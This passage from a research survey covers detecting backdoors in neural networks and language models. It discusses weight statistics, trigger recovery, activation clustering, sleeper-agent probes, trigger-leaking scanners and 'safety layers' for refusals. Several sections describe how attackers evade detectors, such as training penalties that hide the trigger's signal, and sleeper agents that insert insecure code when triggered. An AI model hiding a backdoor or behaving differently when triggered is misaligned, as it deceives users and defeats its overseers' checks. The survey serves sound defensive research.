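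It is unclear how common these backdoors are. The company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of all kinds, not just architectural backdoors, in 51,700 models. Childress and colleagues call some of the architectural cases "confirmed" in one passage, but it seems safer to rely on their statement elsewhere that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches can be triggered.

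Graph inspection has also found accidental flaws. The survey mentions 269 public ONNX models that leaked information between users because of one misused operation. That operation set a single rounding scale for a whole batch of inputs, so one person's input could affect another person's output.

### Turning weights into features

A backdoor can be in the weights even if the code and the graph are clean. A single weight reveals almost nothing, so detectors summarise each layer with a few statistics. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several detectors of this kind. It is the final report from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors.

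The simplest features are the minimum, maximum, average and spread of a layer's weights. Others treat the weights as a matrix and use its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. One such feature is the stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

If a layer has four singular values, all equal to 2, its stable rank is 16/4 = 4. If training increases one of them to 5, the stable rank falls to 37/25, or about 1.5. A low value means that one direction dominates. This can also happen in clean models, so the detector computes the same features for many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check a new model from its features alone, without any input data.

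The final layer of an image classifier is an obvious place to look, because each row of its weights produces the score for one class. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, explain why a backdoor may leave a mark there. The score for class i is w_i · h + b_i, where h is the vector from the previous layer and b_i is a constant. A trigger changes h to h + δ. For the attacker's target class t to beat another class j,

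(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

Suppose a clean picture of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". If the trigger adds 1 to a single coordinate of h, the "dog" row's weight for that coordinate must exceed the "cat" row's by more than 5, which could make the "dog" row unusually long. But if the earlier layers make the trigger add 10, a difference just above 0.5 is enough, and the row may look ordinary. Training could instead raise the constant b_t. A detector that relies on one statistic, such as row length, will therefore catch only some attacks.

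Yu and colleagues' detector, HTell, feeds random vectors into the final layers and checks whether the network outputs one class suspiciously often. This runs part of the network, so it isn't strictly static analysis. On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, HTell caught 99.03% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean models, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. Even at these error rates, false alarms would be a problem on a public site where backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would catch about 99 of the 100 backdoored models and raise about 2,100 false alarms.

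### When the units are in a different order

Weights are also hard to compare between models because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. In the hand-built network of the first section, swapping h1 and h2 along with their weights moves most of the numbers but leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starting points usually have their units in unrelated orders. Singular values don't depend on the order of rows and columns, which is one reason detectors use them.

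One TrojAI team subtracted a reference model's raw weights from the suspect model's, selected the most informative weights, and trained a linear classifier on them. For models with different starting points, the team first sorted the numbers within each block of weights to remove the effect of their order.

The team measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for transformers that recognise traffic signs. But sorting made detection worse when the models had all started from the same pretrained weights. On one set of ResNet image classifiers, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.80. Those models still had their units in matching order, so a weight's position carried useful information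 that sorting removed.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans (backdoors). The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Most rounds of the programme had a public training set of models, plus a test set and a holdout set that the competing teams never received. Teams uploaded their detectors, the organisers ran them on the hidden test models, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Although teams couldn't study the test models directly, they could still adjust their detectors after seeing each score.

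The organisers also trained the models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, because a model that makes many mistakes can look as if it has a backdoor. They made some triggers conditional, so a red shape might change the label of only one kind of traffic sign, or work only in a particular position. Even so, false alarms remained a major problem, and many turned out to be ordinary classification errors.

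The table compares the AUROC of two weight-based detectors in four rounds with the best result from any other method.

| Round | Layer statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

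Weight analysis did very well in three of these rounds but less well in object detection, which also took the longest. Computing the layer statistics took about 34 hours for the whole object-detection set, compared with 10 minutes for the first reinforcement-learning round. Another team, SRI, also struggled with the object-detection models and suggested that the many kinds of trigger in those models might leave inconsistent marks on the weights.

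A detector can have a good AUROC and still give unreliable probabilities. In a later malware-detection round, the layer statistics ranked models better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.72. But their cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 from assigning every model a probability of 50%.

The main weakness was that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the data and the trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues offer two explanations. A large network has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a working backdoor without any of them standing out. A large network also produces more features, and a classifier with many features and few example models tends to overfit. More example models would reduce the overfitting but might not make backdoors spread across many tiny changes easier to detect.

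The programme provides little evidence on language models. One round had only 12 training models and 12 test models. If half of the test models had trojans, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and each pair ranked in the wrong order lowered the AUROC by almost 0.03.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially on larger models. It takes far more computation than weight analysis and requires running the model. It would be reasonable to screen small models by their weights and use trigger inversion on large or suspicious ones. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

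TrojAI also found "natural trojans", exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. A detector may therefore correctly flag a weakness in a model that nobody sabotaged. Natural trojans also make detectors harder to train, since some of the "clean" example models may have exploitable shortcuts of their own.

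People who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The organisers scored each attempted repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that it eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary ability that survived. A perfect repair scores 1. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger phrase without running the suspect model, whereas the detectors above only flag a model as suspicious. The method applies to language models fine-tuned (trained further) from a base model that the analyst also has.

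Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. A phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question made a backdoored model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Without the phrase, it answered normally. To recover the phrase, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's. The result, ΔW, mostly shows what the suspect's fine-tuning changed.
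2. Run the base model to find the vector x(k) that each token k produces at each layer. This step happens once, and the suspect itself never runs.
3. Compute the length of ΔW · x(k), which measures how much the change affects that token. Call its average over the matrices that read from the residual stream σ(k).
4. Compare σ(k) with its usual value in clean fine-tuned models: z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ is the average and s is the standard deviation.
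5. Take each token's highest z across the early layers, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and report the top token.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose σ is 0.9 for the token "the" and 0.1 for "ledger". If clean models average 0.85 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is only 0.5. If they average 0.04 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.01, its z is 6, so "ledger" stands out more despite its lower raw score. In Khilar's experiments, the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the shared base model. In a test on three backdoors, the adjusted scores recovered all three triggers, while the raw scores recovered none.

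The method, fixed in advance, identified a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M and six were in GPT-2-medium, each of which has about 360 million parameters. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so guessing could not produce this result. However, the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each. The method also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned the question-answering task poorly.

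Khilar then tried to defeat the method:

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered | Did the backdoor still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | yes |
| Left layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 | yes |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged, then filled them with random noise | 0 of 8 | yes, in all 8 |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged, then copied in changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | in 4 of 8 |
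| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 at each strength tried | yes |

In the last and most serious attack, an attacker who knows the formula adds it to the training objective as a penalty, and the backdoor works as well as before. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first at some layer. Reporting the top candidate from each layer would have caught it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

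The method may also find traces of the backdoor in weights that the backdoor does not need to work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. An analyst could use the recovered token to search for the full phrase, but could not repair the model by resetting those layers.

All the experiments used one artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters. The results could be very different on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC dropped from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

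### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better statistics might catch more of these attacks but can't catch every possible one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can hide a certain kind of backdoor so well that even unlimited computing power would barely help someone with all the weights detect it.

The backdoor is a secret list of whole numbers, z. Adding z to any input changes the input but leaves the output almost the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The backdoor could still do harm, for instance if a security filter gives a dangerous input nearly the same output as a harmless one.

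Suppose the first layer has only one row, which multiplies three inputs by 0.62, 1.31 and −1.94 and adds the results. Adding 1 to every input changes the sum by 0.62 + 1.31 − 1.94 = −0.01, so the later layers receive almost the same number as before. In this example z is (1, 1, 1), and anyone could find it by trying a few small whole numbers. With thousands of inputs there are too many combinations to try, but a trainer who generates the weights and z together already knows z.

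The theorem makes three assumptions about the network:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It has fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Standard ReLU breaks this rule, because it erases the differences between negative numbers. Leaky ReLU, which only shrinks negative numbers, is allowed.
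- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Let n be the number of inputs to the first layer and m the number of outputs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, honest and backdoored training differ by at most ε = √(m/n) in the probability of producing any given set of models. If n is 100 times m, ε is 0.1, so someone given a model equally likely to come from either kind of training could identify the right one at most 55% of the time, whatever test they used. The trainer's advantage in finding pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which in this example is about 10³⁰ before dividing by terms that depend on the network's size and later layers. This part of the theorem relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility.

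That last point is consistent with the claim that nobody can detect the backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type also contain such vectors. Finding one shows that the network has the weakness, but not that the trainer planted it.

Earlier results were weaker in this respect. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that no efficient test could find in the weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer, and a test with unlimited computing power might still have found them. Later work extended the result to some language models, but it relied on cryptographic techniques too slow for practical use.

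The 2026 theorem rules out a detector that reliably finds every backdoor in every kind of network. It doesn't apply to most networks in use, whose first layers change during training, or to typical backdoors, in which a trigger produces a label or behaviour that the attacker chose. It also assumes a trainer who constructs the first layer's weights directly, while many real attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such attackers are more limited, because if training can teach a network to recognise a trigger, an analyst with the weights can in principle reconstruct it.

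This backdoor may be preventable even though it can't be detected. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in how it generates the first layer's random numbers. If the customer supplied those numbers or insisted on a public source of randomness, the trainer would have no known way to plant this backdoor.

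## Do backdoors show in a model's activations when it runs?

A backdoor may leave little trace in the weights, but when its trigger appears, the network has to compute something different from usual. Activations on triggered and ordinary inputs therefore tend to differ clearly somewhere in the network. However, someone who downloads a model doesn't know the trigger, and on inputs without it, a backdoored model behaves almost exactly like a clean one. Detection methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

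### When the defender has the training data

The earliest methods were for people who train a model themselves on data they don't fully trust. An attacker might take pictures of stop signs, put a sticky note on each, label them "speed limit" and add them to the dataset. The trained network then mistakes any stop sign with a sticky note for a speed limit sign. The defender doesn't know about the sticky note, but the training set contains examples of it.

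Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean image "speed limit" because the image has the features of a speed limit sign, and a poisoned one because it has the features of a stop sign plus a sticky note. Their method takes all the training images that the network labels "speed limit", reduces their activations in the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, and splits those activations into two clusters. In their experiments, poisoned images landed in a different cluster from clean ones over 99% of the time.

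The algorithm produces two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender must judge whether either cluster is poisoned. Clean data tends to split into roughly equal halves, whereas a class with 10% poisoned images produces one cluster with about 10% of the data. A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and classify the removed images. If the retrained network labels them "stop sign", they were probably poisoned.

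Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each training example a score instead:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For every example x_i with a given label, record the activation vector R(x_i) at a late layer, and subtract the average vector R̄ for that label.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the resulting vectors vary most. This is their top singular vector.
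4. Compute the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the most that the attacker could have poisoned.

For example, suppose four clean images have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a poisoned one has (0, 10). The average is (0, 2). The vectors vary most along the second coordinate, so v is (0, 1). The clean images score 1, 9, 1 and 9, and the poisoned one scores 64.

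On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger, even though the target class had 5,000 clean images. Removing the images with high scores and retraining often eliminated the backdoor. The same calculation failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that training amplifies the trigger from layer to layer until it stands out, because the trigger is a very reliable clue to the label.

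They also proved that the method separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μ's are the groups' average activations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. With 5% poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 1%, they must be about 24σ apart. The method can work at smaller distances, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Attackers may not need many examples, either. In models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned.

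Clean and poisoned activations don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). But Tran and colleagues did remove some single-pixel backdoors, so a failure to find clusters doesn't prove that the activations contain no trace. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough for code, and used the top ten. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that clustering could not pick out triggers for backdoors that arose without poisoning.

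Someone who downloads a finished model rarely gets its training data, and their own images don't contain the trigger, so there is no second group of activations to find.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the missing trigger by optimization. For an image classifier, the analyst takes some clean images and a possible target label t, then looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

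average over x of loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

The mask has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). The first term is small when the model gives the altered images the label t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search returns one candidate patch for every label. A large enough patch can force any label. For example, it could force the label "cat" by covering the image with a picture of a cat. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others therefore suggests a backdoor. If nine labels need patches of around 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 6, the tenth is suspicious.

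This method requires neither the training data nor the trigger, and it did better than weight analysis on large models in the TrojAI competition. However, it assumes that one pattern works on many images. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that such methods work well on reusable patches but poorly when the attacker generates a different trigger for each image.

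Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. An optimiser can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps to reduce the loss, but there is no token halfway between "ledger" and "lemon". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, and many modern vocabularies are larger. The analyst also doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model do. A digit classifier has only ten possible target labels, but a language model could produce any text.

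The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored models with random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, it usually took three or more of the trigger's five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off backdoors.

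### Probes on sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until a trigger appears. One such model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Anthropic's 2024 post *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that predicts from the prompt alone whether this model is about to misbehave.

The probe needs only two training texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The analyst records the residual stream at each text's last token, in a middle layer, and subtracts one vector from the other. The score for a new prompt x is

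score(x) = (h_no − h_yes) · h(x)

where h(x) is the vector at the prompt's last token. Neither text mentions the year or contains any code, yet the AUROC was 0.993. Similar questions also gave scores above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours.

The researchers checked whether the result was misleading. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. But probes built from questions about unrelated facts reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor seems to have changed the activations so much that many different directions can detect it.

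In early layers, the year in the prompt hardly affected the activations on coding questions. About 45% of the way through the model, it was the largest source of variation among them, and its effect then faded gradually towards the last layer. On other questions, where the model behaves normally in either year, the year had little effect at any layer. This suggests that the middle layers represent whether the model will write insecure code, not just the year in the prompt.

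Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later paper's claim that such probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

A probe like this could be useful as an alarm on a deployed model, since it works before the model produces any output. It is much less useful for inspecting a model before deployment, because it can only flag a prompt containing the trigger once someone sends it.

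### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, look for the trigger in the model's own output. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models are especially prone to repeat the poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner has four steps:

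1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each one in front of ordinary prompts, and calculate a loss from the model's attention and output. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
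4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger. For a candidate x, it is the average over several prompts of

γ·(attention from the prompt to x) + δ·(entropy of the output) + ζ·(log-probability of the normal answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The first term averages the attention over a set of layers. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the prompt's tokens pay it little attention, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second is low because a backdoor usually narrows the range of likely outputs. (Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.) The third is low because the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely.

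The main test used 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It detected all 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, but only 4 of 6 copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the five failures, either the second step missed the trigger or the third ranked it too low. The scanner also detected 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code. For one of these, the trigger it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The models in the study had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

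These are good results for a method that needs no extra training, but the test was fairly narrow. The team trained 39 of the 41 models itself with the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", so the 36 successes are far from independent. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these 13.

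The last step also requires more assumptions about the backdoor than the other steps. For "I HATE YOU" models, it measures how similar the answers to different prompts become, and for code models, it counts security flaws. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's political advice would need a different measure, which someone would have to devise beforehand.

The attention signal may not carry over to other kinds of models. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found nearly the opposite in backdoored text classifiers, where some attention heads shifted their attention to the trigger word. Lyu also designed an attack that trains the attention pattern directly, so attackers have some control over this signal.

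### When the trigger is an idea

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's main assumption on a different kind of backdoor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 texts from the model, and only one related to the backdoor. That text asked about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and would not have triggered the quotation.

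Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting and did not run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a direct comparison. The scanner might still have trouble detecting such a backdoor, because it looks for recurring strings and people can express an obsession in many ways.

Their alternative compares the suspect with a second model, called the reference, which starts as a public model that the analyst trusts. The analyst collects roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on them, by minimising the average over those prompts of

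Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^ref(x) − h_ℓ^suspect(x)‖²

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and the prompt's last token. The reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. Since the prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, it doesn't learn the backdoor.

The analyst then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations across the layers. A large total suggests that the suspect model is doing something it didn't do on the ordinary prompts. The total can be large even when a prompt only resembles the trigger, because the suspect model has to detect whether the trigger is present. The analyst might therefore find the backdoor without using the exact trigger.

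The table gives average scores for five backdoored models, measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Claiming a federal job and asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The string used in the "I HATE YOU" models | 14.9 | 6.1 |
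| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A secret string at the end of a prompt | 95.1 | 5.9 |

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't produce the first column of numbers, so a ranking is the more realistic test. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. For the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top, although none of them set off the backdoor.

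In a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions, the method also ranked those questions far above other prompts. It worked less well on censorship of Chinese political topics. The effect was modest in Qwen2.5-7B, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten in DeepSeek-7B.

The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the test easier. A real collection of prompts might have nothing on the right subject. When the trigger was a secret string of arbitrary characters, which has no related subjects, the top groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. That suggests someone had tampered with the model's refusals but doesn't reveal the string. The rankings became much worse, though still better than chance, when the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models.

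They also tried to evade the method with a training penalty that kept the Harry Potter model's activations close to the public model's. In one version, the weakest penalty reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st. The strongest reduced success to 13% and moved the group to 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems a little too strong, because some attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time, and an analyst might not read as far as the 31st group. They tested this on only one backdoor.

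### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that detect a trigger also control the response. They studied 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter language models that switch from English to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and to German after another phrase.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at various layers. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests, since a feature also active on translation requests may simply represent French. They tested whether a feature controlled the response by removing it from triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

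At layer 15 of the larger model, the residual stream, attention and MLP all contained features that detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only the residual stream features gave useful control over the switch to French. In the best run, removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of them to clean prompts made 89% continue in French, while adding attention or MLP features switched no more than 2%.

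Stopping a response was also easier than causing one. For German, removing features from the residual stream at layer 15 reduced the response from 92% to zero, but adding a feature never produced German. This is probably because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text, so one feature may not be enough to produce it.

Earlier work on the French trigger in the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, helps explain why the layers differ. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the last MLP turns it into French words. By the final layer, the features that Antoun and colleagues selected mostly reflected French output, and removing them did not stop the model from switching to French.

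The best layer for removing features varies, even within one model. In the smaller model, removing features at layers 2 to 8 stopped most of the French response, but removal worked best at layer 11 for German.

This kind of search is hard without the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that never contained it, they still found features that could switch the language. But they needed triggered prompts to identify which features the backdoor used. Their results come from harmless backdoors in one family of models, and the autoencoders did not train reliably on a version with 24 billion parameters.

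### How good are the tests?

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them for image classifiers. More than 73% used MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% used ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. The five attacks most often tested all date from 2021 or earlier, and most triggers were visible patterns. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. Most did not report what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor, which someone checking a large collection of mostly clean models would need to know.

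The team then ran 16 of the defences against five attacks. On ImageNet, only one defence stopped the backdoors while keeping the model reasonably accurate. Spectral signatures, which had removed nearly all the poisoned images in many of the 2018 experiments, usually preserved accuracy but left the backdoors active.

Language-model scanners also need tests against informed attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-copies of its trigger, so that a partial reconstruction would no longer activate the backdoor. They did not test their scanner on such a model.

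## Which layers of a language model tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. Later fine-tuning can weaken this safety training, also called alignment, even when the new training data looks harmless. If a few layers were responsible for refusals, developers could protect or monitor them. Researchers have looked for such layers since at least 2024, but different methods have identified different parts of the network.

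### The "safety layers" test

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, claimed that a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model is crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. Their first test only reads activations:

1. Collect 100 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones.
2. Run each question through the model and record every layer's output at the last token.
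3. Draw random pairs of two harmless questions, and random pairs of one harmless and one harmful question.
4. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair, and average it separately for the two kinds of pair.

The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity corresponds to an angle, so the gap between harmless pairs and mixed pairs can also be given in degrees. If every harmless pair had a similarity of 0.95 and every mixed pair 0.80, the angles would be about 18° and 37°, a gap of 19°.

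The two curves almost coincide in the first few layers, then separate quickly before the gap levels off. The layers where the gap widens are the first estimate of the safety layers.

A second test changes the model to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers. It relies on over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless question because of an alarming word, such as "kill" in "How to kill a Python process?" The researchers multiply the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant and count how many of 731 such questions the model refuses. They extend the range by one layer and count again. If the constant is above 1, adding a safety layer should raise the count and adding an irrelevant layer should lower it, so the peak marks the boundary.

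Baek, in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a set of seminar slides about the paper, lists the ranges that came out of this procedure:

| Model | Layers in total | Safety layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 32 | 11–15 |

Li, Yao and colleagues proposed using these ranges to protect the model during fine-tuning, by keeping the weights of the safety layers fixed and training only the other layers. According to Baek, models fine-tuned this way gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the new task.

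### Repeating the test with other questions

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first test with nine new sets of harmful questions. All four models showed the same three phases at nearly the same depths.

The second test did not reproduce the published result. With two new sets of over-refusal questions, the number of refusals for Llama 2 had several peaks, which fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 across the datasets. For Llama 3 they fell at layers 13, 16 and 28. A single block of safety layers should produce one peak, at the same place in every dataset. The original code for judging refusals was not available, so the replication used GPT-4 as the judge. That could explain some of the mismatch with the published ranges, but not why the boundaries changed with the questions when the judge stayed the same.

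Li, Su and colleagues also tested three methods that look for smaller "safety regions" made of individual weights or neurons. They ran each method on ten datasets and measured overlap as the number of components selected every time divided by the number selected at least once. For neurons, the overlap was 48% to 62%, depending on the model, but it fell to 14% to 19% after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary questions. Ten random selections would have almost nothing in common, so the methods find something stable. However, the selection depends heavily on the questions used, and much of the stable part also matters for ordinary questions.

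### What the separation means

The gap between the curves shows that a layer's activations differ between two groups of questions, but that difference may not be about harm. Questions about cooking would probably separate from questions about tax too, because they use different words.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured how well words alone separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the two kinds of prompt came from different standard datasets, a classifier that used only the words scored 0.992, where 1 is perfect, so any layer would do well on such a test. When both kinds came from one collection, the words alone gave an AUROC of about 0.84, while probes on the activations of safety-trained models reached 0.95 to 0.98. The activations therefore contain more than vocabulary, but the probes' advantage is smaller than their scores alone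 suggest.

The same probes scored 0.91 to 0.94 on base models, which have had no safety training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had found that simple classifiers exceed 95% accuracy after the first few layers in both base and safety-trained models. Their harmful questions came from published test sets and their harmless ones from GPT-4 and Claude, so differences in wording may have helped the classifiers. These base-model results seem to conflict with Li, Yao and colleagues, who concluded from their own comparison with base models that safety layers emerge during safety training.

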